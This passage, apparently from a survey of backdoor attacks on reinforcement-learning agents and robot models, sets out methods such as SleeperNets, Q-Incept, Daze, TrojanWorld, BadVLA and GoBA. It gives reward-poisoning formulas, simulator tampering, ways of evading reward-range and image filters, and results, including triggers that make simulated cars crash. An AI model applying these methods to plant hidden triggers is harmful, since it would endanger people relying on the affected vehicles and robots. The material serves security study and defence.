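*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* also presents InfrectroRL, an attack that edits a policy's parameters after training. The attacker needs no training, validation or test data, and could be anyone who handles the model between training and use, such as someone who uploads an altered copy. The paper reports that, in tests on six Atari games, the attack had near-perfect success in most settings, and the altered policies played well in most games when the trigger was absent. InfrectroRL also evaded two leading defences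 for reinforcement learning.

A developer can therefore keep the data, the environment and the training run clean and still deploy a backdoored policy. Comparing the file with a fingerprint that the original trainer published would reveal the change, but it would not help against a dishonest trainer.

### Corrupting what an agent predicts

Some agents have a world model, a network that summarises what the agent has observed and predicts what would follow from different actions. A separate decision module uses this information to choose an action:

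$$a_t = \Pi\left(W(h_t)\right)$$

where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions, $W$ the world model and $\Pi$ the decision module. The attacks described so far change how the agent acts on its observations. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanWorld*, leave $\Pi$ untouched and change only $W$.

Suppose an agent that plans ahead is opening a drawer. Its world model normally scores pulling the handle at 10 and moving the arm away at 7. When the trigger is in view, the altered model raises the score for moving away to 12. The planner correctly picks the action with the higher score, so the arm moves away. Testing the planner with correct scores would reveal no fault.

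The attacker starts with a clean agent, freezes its decision module and trains the world model further so that the agent takes the target action when the trigger is visible, keeps taking it for some steps afterwards, and otherwise acts as before. If the agent plans, the attacker trains the world model to rank plans that begin with the target action above other plans. Other agents use an actor, a network that turns the world model's summary directly into an action. For these, the attacker calculates how the summary would have to change for the actor to produce the target action, and adjusts the world model to make that change. This second version mainly corrupts the agent's summary of the present, although Huang and colleagues describe both as steering the agent's imagination.

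The trigger was a magenta sphere in a simulated scene, visible for about 16% of the episode. The table gives averages for two movement tasks. The action error is the distance from the target action, so a low value means the attacker has control.

| Agent | Decision module | Error, clean agent with sphere | Error, sphere visible | Error, sphere gone | Drop in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Actor | 0.957 | 0.030 | 0.138 | 45% |
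| R2-Dreamer | Actor | 0.952 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 47% |
| TD-MPC2 | Planner | 0.883 | 0.217 | 0.866 | 18% |

The first two agents, which have recurrent memory, kept taking the target action after the sphere disappeared. TD-MPC2, which plans from a short window of observations, soon recovered. When the sphere stayed in view throughout one task, TD-MPC2's return fell by 99.8%.

These experiments used only ten episodes per condition. On some other benchmarks, even clean agents completed up to 25% fewer tasks when the sphere appeared. The action errors are therefore more reliable evidence than the drops in task success. Moving the sphere by two centimetres also weakened the attacker's control in a drawer-opening task. Huang and colleagues have not tested real cameras or much larger world models.

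Three defences were adapted to DreamerV3 and tested on one task. Removing inactive neurons reduced the drop in return from 50% to 28%, but the agent still took the target action while the sphere was visible. SHINE left the attack intact and cut normal performance by a third, while Neural Cleanse made almost no difference. The attacker tuned the world model to a particular decision module, so it is unclear whether the backdoor would survive if the customer trained a new one.

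### How realistic the access is

An attacker needs access twice, once to plant the backdoor and again to show the trigger.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies or alters | How the attacker shows the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BAFFLE | A tenth of the training log | Changes sensor readings or a camera image |
| UBA-ORL | Two batches of episodes, one later deleted | Changes six sensor readings |
| SCAB | A practice opponent or teammate | Stands still for four steps |
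| TrojanentRL | A component of the training software | Alters the game image |
| InfrectroRL | The parameters of a finished policy | Alters the game image |
| TrojanWorld | A complete world model | Places an object in view |

Poisoning a log is easy for whoever maintains it, but much harder for one contributor among many. The Hopper log in Gong and colleagues' tests has two million records, and the attacker would have to supply 200,000 of them. Suppliers of simulators or robot demonstrations may have opportunities similar to a log maintainer's. TrojanWorld's attacker needs full control of the world model's training, which is realistic for a supplier but is at least as much access as a hired trainer has. InfrectroRL requires less access, since someone who only redistributes a model could carry it out.

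In the attack by Wang and colleagues, poisoning the data before deployment is of little use unless the attacker can also overwrite a working robot's velocity readings. They consider this step less practical than uploading the poisoned data, because redundant sensors may expose physically inconsistent readings. TrojanWorld uses an object as the trigger, which avoids this problem if the results carry over to real cameras.

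Once a developer has agreed to run the attacker's agent, SCAB requires only ordinary access at both stages. It is the least reliable of these attacks when the victim has no memory, with about a third of triggers succeeding in Pong and Boxing.

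## Attacks with less and less control over reward, 2024–2026

TrojDRL gives the agent a reward of +1 for taking the target action in a triggered state and −1 for any other action. These fixed rewards can be too small to make the agent prefer the target action. Suppose the target action ends the episode, while another action leads to a later return of 10. Ignoring discounting, the target action has a return of 1 and the other action has a return of −1 + 10 = 9, so the agent learns to avoid the target action.

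A fixed reward of 6 for the target action and −6 for the other would solve the problem here, because the actions would then be worth 6 and −6 + 10 = 4. But the attacker would have to know in advance how much return is at stake, and that differs between states and tasks. *SleeperNets*, by Ethan Rathbun, Christopher Amato and Alina Oprea, proves that for any fixed amount the attacker chooses, there is a task whose future rewards outweigh it.

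A very large payment can also spoil the agent's normal behaviour, because the agent may go out of its way to see more triggers. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can reach the finish by a short path or by one that is a step longer. Suppose the trigger appears in each state along the way with probability $\beta$ and pays $c$, and that finishing pays $F$. The longer path is then better if

$$\beta c > (1-\gamma)F$$

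With a trigger in one state per 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.99, this happens once the bonus exceeds ten times the reward for finishing. The agent would then take the slow path even in clean tests.

In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the same conflict in experiments. They ran TrojDRL with a range of fixed backdoor rewards on 38 backdoor designs in six tasks, and no single reward value worked for every design. Larger rewards tended to make the backdoor more reliable but the agent worse at its normal task.

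### Cancelling the future return

The SleeperNets attacker has broken into the machine on which the agent trains. After the agent finishes an episode, the attacker changes the observations and rewards in selected steps of the recording before the learning algorithm uses them. The attacker can therefore see what followed each action before setting that action's reward, which TrojDRL's attacker cannot do.

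Let $\tilde{s}$ be state $s$ with the trigger added, $a^\dagger$ the target action and $V$ the value of a state under the agent's current policy in the poisoned task. When the agent acts in a triggered state, the attacker sets the reward to

$$R'(\tilde{s},a,s') = \mathbb{1}[a=a^\dagger] - \gamma V(s')$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a=a^\dagger]$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The attacker also changes the reward for the step that led into the triggered state:

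$$R'(s,a,\tilde{s}') = R(s,a,s') - \gamma V(\tilde{s}') + \gamma V(s')$$

In the example, nothing follows the target action, so its total return is just its reward of 1. The other action now has a reward of 0 − 10 = −10, and the return of 10 that follows brings its total to 0. The agent prefers the target action by a margin of 1, which would be the same if the future return were 1,000.

The second formula protects normal behaviour. The triggered state is worth only 1 to an agent that takes the target action there. If the same state without the trigger is worth 10, the attacker adds −1 + 10 = 9 to the previous step's reward. That step is then worth as much as it would be without the trigger, so the agent has no reason to seek out or avoid triggered states.

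### What the proof guarantees

The paper proves two results:

- A policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there.
- A policy is optimal in ordinary states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal in the clean task.

Both proofs start from the rule that a state's value is the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. In a triggered state, the $-\gamma V(s')$ in the reward cancels the value of the next state. All that remains is

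$$V(\tilde{s}) = \pi(a^\dagger \mid \tilde{s})$$

which is the probability of the target action, and the agent maximises it by making that probability 1. In ordinary states, the corrections cancel as well, so the values satisfy the same equations as in the clean task. These equations have only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. Every policy is therefore worth exactly as much in ordinary states as before, and the best policy stays the best.

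The guarantees assume that triggered states never occur in the clean task, that each one corresponds to a single clean state, and that the attacker knows $V$ exactly. They also describe only optimal policies, which a neural network may never reach. In practice, the attacker estimates the value of a state by adding up the discounted rewards recorded after it. The reward in a triggered state becomes

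$$r_t = \pm c - \alpha\gamma\hat{V}(s_{t+1})$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the estimate and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the future return the attacker cancels.

### SleeperNets in six environments

The researchers compared SleeperNets with the weak version of TrojDRL, which also leaves the agent's actions alone. They tested both attacks on agents trained with PPO to play two Atari games and a racing game, merge a car on a highway, control a robot car and trade Bitcoin. To measure success, they added the trigger to every state of a clean episode and calculated how often the agent chose the target action. The table gives returns as a share of a clean agent's, capped at 100%.

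| Environment | Poisoned training steps | SleeperNets: success | SleeperNets: return | TrojDRL: success | TrojDRL: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Qbert | 0.03% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
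| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% | 99.0% | 57.2% | 91.4% |

A fixed reward did almost as well in the Atari games and in trading, where the agent can usually correct one bad action at the next step. It did much worse in the driving tasks. In Highway Merge, the target action is to merge right, which can cause a crash.

The 100% figures are the best results from several settings, averaged over three training runs. In Car Racing, success rose from 22–23% when the attacker cancelled none of the future return to at least 97% when the attacker cancelled all of it, which supports the theory. Highway Merge is less clear because SleeperNets reached 100% without cancelling any future return ($\alpha = 0$), using a reward of 40, while TrojDRL reached 57% with the same reward. That advantage must come from other differences between the attacks, such as editing the episode after it has ended.

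The attacker can also stop poisoning whenever the backdoor works perfectly and resume if it weakens. This lowered the share of poisoned steps to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading.

### Keeping rewards within the normal range

In the example, SleeperNets needs a reward of −10, which a developer could easily notice if the normal rewards all lie between −1 and 1. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which would turn the −10 back into −1 and restore the original comparison of 1 with 9.

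The same three researchers raise this objection to their own attack in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2025). Qbert's rewards lie between 0 and 1 after the usual processing, but SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A rule that flags any reward outside the normal range would catch both attacks without false alarms.

The new attack, Q-Incept, changes the record of what the agent did. Suppose the agent took the good action in the example and went on to earn 10. The attacker adds the trigger to the recorded observation, replaces the recorded action with the target action and sets the reward to 1. According to the record, the target action led to a total of 11. If the attacker leaves the good action in the record and sets its reward to −1, its total is 9. The agent learns to prefer the target action, although every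 reward stays within the normal range.

The agent never experiences what the target action does. TrojDRL's strong attacker forces the agent to take the target action in the game, so the record also includes the bad consequences, and the attacker gains less from changing actions.

The theory behind Q-Incept describes an idealised version in which taking the target action in a triggered state has the same consequences as taking the best action in the clean state. Writing $Q'$ for the value of an action in the poisoned task,

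$$Q'(\tilde{s},a^\dagger) \;\ge\; \max_{a} Q'(s,a) \;\ge\; Q'(\tilde{s},b) \quad \text{for any other action } b$$

The first inequality holds because the attacker can add a bonus to the target action, and the second because the attacker can only subtract from the others. The target action is therefore always optimal under the trigger. The redirection can raise the value of a poor policy but does not raise the value of an optimal one, so the best policies in clean states stay the same. As with SleeperNets, the proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally.

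A real attacker does not know which action is best. Q-Incept therefore trains its own value network, $\hat{Q}$, on the agent's experience and scores each recorded step by

$$F(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}(s',a')\right]$$

where the second term is the average estimate over the agent's experience. The attacker mostly picks steps with scores far from zero. If the score is positive, the attacker records the target action in place of the real one. If it is negative, the attacker usually keeps the bad action, so that the agent associates ignoring the trigger with a bad outcome. The attacker then sets the reward to the highest value seen so far for the target action and the lowest for any other.

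### Results with limited rewards

The table compares the three attacks when each must keep rewards within the range the attacker has observed. The clean returns for the Atari games come from later tests by Rathbun and colleagues.

| Environment | Poisoned training steps | Q-Incept: success | SleeperNets: success | TrojDRL: success | Q-Incept: return | Clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 461 | 477 |
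| Qbert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% | 18,381 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% | 392 | 380 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% | 583 | 629 |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 12.0 | – |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% | −45.5 | – |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 14.9 | – |

Limiting the rewards badly weakened the older attacks in most environments. Breakout was the exception, probably because the player can often stand still for several steps without consequence. TrojDRL's 99.3% on Breakout is surprising because Kiourti and colleagues' attack had failed on that game without the −1 punishment, and the game's normal rewards are never negative. The new test used PPO instead of A3C, so the earlier failure may have depended on the training method.

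In CAGE-2, the success rate stayed below 5% unless the attack changed the recorded actions. In Highway Merge, the value network limited the attack because the agent trains quickly, which left the network little time to learn. Training the value network in advance raised Q-Incept's success rate to 93%, but an attacker would need access to the task beforehand. Even the 62% result required poisoning a tenth of all steps, far more than in the other environments.

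Q-Incept also slows training, because its value network takes time to train. On one desktop computer, Qbert training ran at 730 steps per second with Q-Incept and 1,038 with SleeperNets. A developer who knew the usual speed might notice the slowdown.

The researchers then tested Q-Incept against Bharti and colleagues' filter, which projects observations onto the directions that vary in clean play. With an ordinary checkerboard trigger, the filter cut the attack's success rate to 18% and kept the return high, but it left a visible smudge where the checkerboard had been. An attacker who runs the same filter in advance can train the agent to respond to the smudge. Against an agent trained this way, no setting of the filter both stopped the attack and preserved the return. The researchers say an attacker could evade BIRD similarly, though they tested only the filter.

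### A simulator that never touches the rewards

Developers often train robots in a simulator written by somebody else. The simulator receives the agent's action and returns the next state, while the developer's own code computes the reward, so a dishonest supplier cannot change or even read the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues designed Daze, an attack that such a supplier could use. It relies on random actions being a bad strategy in almost any useful task.

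The simulator works normally most of the time, but occasionally adds the trigger to the state it returns. What happens next depends on the agent's action:

1. If the action is close enough to the target, the simulator does not carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent continues as if nothing had happened.
2. If the action is too far from the target, the agent becomes "dazed". For the next few steps, the simulator ignores the agent's commands and carries out random actions instead.
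3. The simulator then returns to normal.

In the example, an agent that takes the target action gets the clean state back, takes the good action and earns 10. An agent that ignores the trigger earns only 6 on average, if a few random actions lower the return that much. The agent therefore learns to take the target action, even though every reward it receives is genuine. As in Q-Incept, the harm from the target action never appears in training, only when a real robot carries the action out.

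The length of the daze depends on how far the action was from the target:

$$\text{dazed steps} = \left\lceil k \cdot \lVert a - a^\dagger \rVert_\infty \right\rceil$$

The distance is the largest difference in any single motor command, and $k$ was 8 in the main experiments. The agent therefore loses four steps of control for an action that is off by 0.5 and eight for one that is off by 1. This lets it learn the target action gradually, even if none of its early actions match the target exactly.

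Rathbun and colleagues prove that any optimal policy in the altered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state and is also optimal in the clean task. An agent that always takes the target action when triggered never becomes dazed, so it effectively faces the original task. The proof requires that random actions are never part of an optimal policy and that the agent can distinguish triggered and dazed states from ordinary ones, so the simulator marks dazed states with a small disturbance. If the attacker also accepts actions within some tolerance of the target, an optimal policy only has to come within that tolerance.

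### Daze in games and on robots

The table shows results for PPO agents, averaged over five training runs. The first three tasks use simulated robots, and the researchers built "Intersection" and "Waiter" for real robots. For all five robot tasks, an action counts as a success if every command is within 0.2 of the target.

| Task | Steps with trigger | Dazed steps | Success | Backdoored return | Clean return |
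|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 1% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 1% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |
| Qbert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
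| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

The attack worked in every task. The largest loss of normal performance was 11%, in Waiter. In four tasks (Hopper, Reacher, Qbert and Frogger), the backdoored agent scored better than the clean one. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that occasional random actions may make an agent more robust.

Daze also worked with TD3 and DQN, two training algorithms that learn from stored experience. With TD3, its success rate was at least 99.5% on the first three robots. With DQN, it reached 74% in Breakout at the usual trigger rate and 90% when triggers were about three times as frequent. The length of the daze mattered more than the number of triggers. In Hopper, setting $k$ to 1 kept the success rate at 40% or below, and doubling the trigger rate to 2% did not help.

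The comparison with Q-Incept is less reliable. Daze had higher returns in all four Atari cases, but the Q-Incept returns that Rathbun and colleagues list for a 0.3% poisoning rate match the earlier paper's results for lower rates.

They also transferred two backdoored policies to physical robots with depth cameras. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot had to cross without hitting another robot, but it accelerated and crashed when the trigger was present. In Waiter, the trigger made a larger robot carrying a ball to a table turn sharply left and drop the ball. Rathbun and colleagues believe these are the first reinforcement-learning backdoors to work on real robots. The success rates in the table come from simulation, while the physical evidence is videos and speeds from individual runs. The real rooms also closely matched the simulated ones, with flat walls to hide the background.

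### How much access the attacker still needs

In Daze, the attacker has no access to the rewards but controls which actions the simulator carries out. Q-Incept similarly makes up for weaker control over rewards by rewriting the agent's actions, and it still needs access to the training machine. SCAB also leaves the reward function alone. It uses a practice opponent that loses on purpose to reward the victim, so it only works where the agent trains with another agent.

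A simulator supplier is a more plausible attacker than an intruder who can edit the training data in memory. The customer installs the software willingly, and one altered simulator could affect many projects. But the supplier has to choose the trigger and target action without knowing the customer's task, and a command that makes one robot fall over may be harmless for another.

The trigger is another weakness in these experiments. For the first three robots, it was an extra number appended to the observation, which nothing in the outside world could produce. However, the researchers wanted to compare poisoning methods, not triggers, and the tasks with physical robots show that a visible trigger can also work.

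Defences that rely on clean observations do not help a customer whose only simulator is the altered one. Daze's changes may also resemble domain randomisation, the common practice of varying a simulator's conditions to prepare a robot for the real world. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the customer can inspect. A customer could also check whether the simulated robot moves as commanded, since it does not during a daze. The check would have to distinguish the affected steps, which made up between 0.1% and 2.3% of the total in the experiments, from the variation that the customer expects.

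### Target actions that the agent rarely tries

Continuous actions pose a particular problem for reward-based attacks, because a reward teaches the agent to repeat an action only if the agent has already taken it or a similar one. Suppose a robot has three motors, each of which accepts commands between −1 and 1, and the target is −1 for all three. Uniformly random commands would all fall within 0.2 of the target only once in 1,000 attempts, or about 20 times in a run of two million steps with the trigger in 1% of them.

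Ma and colleagues therefore have their attacker write the target action into some of the recorded steps. They consider this essential for continuous tasks, because no reward can reinforce an action that hardly ever occurs. UNIDOOR also adjusts the reward as training proceeds:

1. The attacker tracks the agent's recent normal performance and the backdoor's success rate, and rescales performance so that the same rules apply to every task.
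2. Poisoning begins only after an initial period of normal training. Backdoors are usually easier to learn than the task itself and could otherwise take over.
3. The attacker then adds triggers, target actions and rewards to the stored experience.
4. If the backdoor is too weak, the attacker raises the reward. If normal performance suffers, the attacker lowers it. The attacker makes few adjustments, because frequent changes can destabilise training.

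UNIDOOR replaces SleeperNets' calculation of the future return with trial and error during a single training run. Ma and colleagues tested it on 11 tasks with 53 backdoor designs and three training algorithms, and report that it outperformed earlier attacks. A later comparison by Li and colleagues supports only a modest advantage over TrojDRL. The attacker has to read and change states, actions and rewards in the agent's stored experience, which is more access than SleeperNets needs.

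In the tests of Daze, Rathbun and colleagues adapted SleeperNets and TrojDRL to continuous actions by making the reward depend on the distance from the target action. On the first three robots, SleeperNets, which never changes actions, succeeded in at most 7.5% of triggered states, while TrojDRL, which forces some target actions, succeeded in 20% to 66%. But SleeperNets did better than TrojDRL on the Intersection task (99.8% compared with 65.5%) and the Waiter task (74.5% compared with 5.4%). The rarity of target actions therefore probably explains some of the failures, but not all of them. The tests did not include UNIDOOR, so it is unclear how Daze compares with a reward-based attack designed for continuous actions.

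### When the developer changes the training method

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on choices developers make for unrelated reasons. A neural network can gradually lose its ability to learn during long training runs, a problem called loss of plasticity. Developers try to prevent this by perturbing the network's weights, penalising certain weights, controlling the activity of its neurons or changing the training procedure.

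*Angel or Demon* (2026) examines how seven of these interventions and five combinations affect backdoor attacks, across 14,664 cases. It identifies three mechanisms. An intervention can disrupt the pathway of neurons the backdoor uses, compress the space in which the network represents its inputs, or amplify the gradients that train the backdoor. Disrupting the pathway should weaken the backdoor, but amplifying the gradients should make it easier to learn, so an intervention that a developer adds only to keep the agent learning could help an attacker.

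The experiments on SleeperNets, Q-Incept and Daze all used the same library of standard training algorithms, mostly with its default settings. The attacks' success rates may be quite different against a developer who adds one of these interventions.

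## Backdoors in vehicle and robot control, 2020–2026

Traffic on a crowded road can become stop-and-go without an obvious cause. One driver brakes slightly too hard, the next brakes harder, and the disturbance travels backwards from car to car. Experiments have shown that a single self-driving car can smooth out these waves by controlling its own speed. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a controller of this kind. They believe theirs was the first backdoor attack on reinforcement learning for traffic.

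### A trigger made of speeds and distances

The controller drives one car on a simulated 230-metre ring road with 21 vehicles. It observes the position and speed of its own car and the car in front, and chooses an acceleration. The reward is higher when all the vehicles stay near the desired speed and change speed as little as possible. A clean controller removed the waves in about 50 seconds.

The trigger is a combination of the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. The driver in front can produce this combination by braking. To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds 800 examples that pair trigger values with harmful accelerations to 80,000 of a trained controller's normal decisions, then retrains the network on the mixture, about 1% of which is poisoned. The researchers chose trigger values within the range that covers 99% of the normal data.

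In the congestion attack, the driver in front slowed down slightly. A clean controller would have accelerated gently, but the backdoored one braked at 2.1 m/s². Five seconds later, a second trigger made it accelerate again. The waves returned about 25 seconds after the first trigger, and some cars came to a complete stop.

In the "insurance attack", the attacker wants the self-driving car to hit them from behind so they can claim damages. The attacker slows to about 2.2 m/s when the self-driving car is 2.2 metres behind and travelling at 4 m/s. A clean controller braked at nearly 3 m/s² and avoided the collision, while the backdoored one accelerated and crashed a second later. The attack worked in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions. Even at constant speed, the gap would have closed in about 1.2 seconds, so the backdoor causes the crash mainly by preventing the car from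 braking.

Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean one. Neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures separated the poisoned examples from the normal ones.

An ordinary driver who brakes hard could set off the insurance attack by accident. Wang and colleagues show that the car drove normally when the attacker did not brake, but they don't report how often normal traffic produces the trigger values. The experiments ran entirely in a traffic simulator, at about 14 km/h, so it is unclear whether a real car's sensors would measure the trigger precisely enough.

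Later driving experiments were also limited to simulation, including BAFFLE's lane-keeping car, SleeperNets' racing car and Q-Incept's highway merging. In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 50 papers and noted that researchers had tried only some of the known classifier attacks on reinforcement learning.

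### Planners guided by language and vision

A car or robot can also use a language model to choose its next action. The model receives a description of the scene and the user's request, and returns a step such as "slow down" or "pick up the cup" for separate control software to carry out. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024) presents BALD, a set of three backdoor attacks on these systems, each aimed at a different component. The paper focuses mainly on fine-tuning, when a developer adapts a general language model to the task. A backdoored model can be dangerous even if the control software works perfectly, because the software will carry out harmful steps too.

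Planners built on vision-language models receive camera images directly, so an attacker can use an object, such as a vase, as the trigger. Because an object looks different from every angle and distance, *BEAT* (2025) describes an attack that trains the planner on many views of the trigger object. The training data consists of normal task recordings, recordings of the attacker's multi-step plan, and matched pairs of recordings with and without the object.

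The model first learns to copy the recordings. In a second stage, called contrastive trigger learning, it learns from the pairs to prefer the attacker's next step when the object is in view and the normal step otherwise. For a robot tidying a kitchen, for example, the only relevant difference between two scenes might be a vase on the counter. The near-miss wall colourings in Colorful Memory served a similar purpose.

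BEAT reached success rates of up to 80% with almost no false activations, and its backdoor also worked in scenes unlike those used in training.

### How robots learn from demonstrations

A vision-language-action model combines planning and control in one network. It receives camera images and an instruction, and outputs the robot's next movement. For an arm with a gripper, this is usually seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to rotate it, and one to open or close the gripper. OpenVLA, an open-source model, divides the range of each number into 256 levels and predicts a level for each number in turn, much as a language model predicts words. π0 uses flow matching, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a smooth sequence of movements.

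These models learn by copying demonstrations, without a reward. If $D_c$ is the set of clean examples and $D_b$ the set of poisoned ones, training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{D_c}\left[\log f_\theta(a_c \mid x_c)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D_b}\left[\log f_\theta(a_b \mid x_b)\right]$$

where $f_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to action $a$ given the images and instruction $x$. The same procedure that teaches the robot to place a bowl on a plate also teaches it whatever the poisoned demonstrations show.

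Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. Its four standard suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, contain ten tasks each.

Attackers either disrupt the user's task or make the robot complete a different one. *TMT* (2026), a paper about detecting backdoors while a robot runs, illustrates both with a robot that should put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Under an attack called BadVLA, the robot moves away from the objects. Under DropVLA, it reaches for an object but its gripper opens at the wrong moment. Under GoBA, it picks up a "toxic box" and carries it away instead.

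### Disrupting the task

*BadVLA* (2025) assumes an attacker who trains the model for the customer, and splits the training into two stages. In the first, the attacker changes only the part of the network that processes images. If $x$ is a clean input, $T(x)$ the same input with the trigger, and $f_{ref}$ the original model, the attacker minimises the average of

$$\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_{ref}(x)\rVert^2 - \alpha\,\lVert f_\theta(T(x))-f_\theta(x)\rVert^2$$

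The first term keeps the network's internal representation of clean images unchanged. The second pushes the representation of triggered images as far from it as possible, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the image-processing part and trains the rest of the network on clean demonstrations. The rest is never trained on the displaced representations, so the robot moves more or less incoherently when the trigger appears.

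OpenVLA models backdoored with a red mug as the trigger completed 95% to 100% of LIBERO tasks when the mug was absent and at most 5% when it was in view. The original models completed 93% to 97% with the same mug in view, so the mug itself did little harm. Using a pixel block or a red stick as the trigger gave similar results.

Two simpler poisoning methods left the robot unable to complete any task, with or without the trigger. One of them paired the trigger with random movements. Later attacks succeeded with ordinary data poisoning on these models by using coherent demonstrations.

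### Completing a task that the attacker chose

Any one of many mistakes will ruin a robot's task, but to put the wrong object in the right place, the robot must approach, grasp, lift, carry and set down that object. If each of these five stages succeeds 95% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 77% of the time. If each succeeds 80% of the time, the figure falls to 33%.

The robot also works in a closed loop, choosing each movement from new camera images. The backdoor has to keep steering the robot even if the hand covers the trigger object or small errors compound and lead to positions that no poisoned demonstration contains. It has to do this while the instruction still names the original task.

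*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared existing attacks on three models and found that almost all caused only failures or simple fixed reactions. It also introduced BackdoorVLA. In 4% of the demonstrations, this attack replaces the whole movement sequence with one for a different task. The trigger combines an object, such as a popcorn container, with a phrase in the instruction. The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's sequence in LIBERO.

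| Model | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 100% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 19.2% | 75.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 87.8% | 53.3% | 44.4% | 21.0% | 51.6% |
| π0-fast | 56.7% | 82.2% | 10.0% | 44.0% | 48.2% |

BadVLA stopped the same three models from completing their tasks in at least 98% of trials on average. The Long suite results are the clearest sign of how much harder it is to control a complete sequence, although π0-fast did even worse on Goal.

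BackdoorVLA's reliance on a phrase in the user's instruction is a practical weakness, because an attacker who can place an object on a table may be unable to change what the user asks the robot to do. GoBA, presented at ICLR 2026, needs only a physical object as its trigger. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a GoBA attacker poisons the training data with demonstrations that link the object to a malicious goal, and needs no access to the model's parameters when the robot is in use.

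### Attacks with 1% of the demonstrations

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* that BackdoorVLA and GoBA both mostly failed to complete the target task when only 1% of the demonstrations were poisoned. They classify FlowHijack, a 2026 attack on models that use flow matching, as an attack that disrupts behaviour, so it does not solve this problem.

They give two reasons for the failures. The model is trained on too few poisoned demonstrations to learn the new sequence, and the far more numerous clean ones push its parameters in other directions. With ordinary training, the clean and poisoned updates conflicted 68% of the time.

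Their own attack first optimises the trigger object. The attacker freezes the model and adjusts the object's texture, size and position in rendered scenes. These changes are meant to shift the model's attention from the object named in the instruction to the trigger, and to make the target movements more likely.

The attacker then trains two small add-ons to each affected layer of the network, one on clean demonstrations and the other on poisoned ones. If $W$ is the layer's original weight matrix, $C$ the clean add-on and $T$ the poisoned one, the attacker finally merges them into a single matrix:

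$$W' = (I+T)(W+C)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. After the merge, the customer receives an ordinary model with no separate component to remove. The full method also corrects poisoned updates that would harm clean behaviour, and rescales $T$ before merging.

The attacker's target task is to place the trigger object on a plate, whatever the user asked for. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites, with 500 clean and 500 triggered episodes for each model and suite. "Normal" is the success rate on the user's task without the trigger, and "target" is the success rate on the attacker's task with it.

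| Model | Clean model, normal | GoBA, normal | GoBA, target | BackdoorVLA, normal | BackdoorVLA, target | Optimised attack, normal | Optimised attack, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.1% | 7.7% | 68.4% | 10.6% | 72.2% | 75.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% | 17.2% | 81.3% | 16.8% | 93.2% | 79.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 89.8% | 13.3% | 85.9% | 17.9% | 91.1% | 78.3% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 89.4% | 13.9% | 90.6% | 16.6% | 93.2% | 80.3% |

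The clean models' results come from other publications and may not be strictly comparable. The comparison is also a hard test for the two older attacks because it uses a lower poisoning rate than BackdoorVLA's original 4%, and different trigger objects and target tasks.

Huang and colleagues also recorded at which stage the attacks failed. In the Spatial suite, robots under all three attacks nearly always approached the trigger object. With GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT, the share of successful episodes fell by 50 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it. With BackdoorVLA, it fell by 45 points between release and stable placement. With the optimised attack, 90% of episodes reached release and 86% ended with the object in place. This is good evidence that, in a targeted attack, getting the robot to sustain the behaviour is harder than getting it to detect the trigger.

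In the Goal suite, GoBA made OpenVLA-OFT fail its original task in 94% of triggered episodes but complete the attacker's task in only 36%, a difference that measuring disruption alone would have missed.

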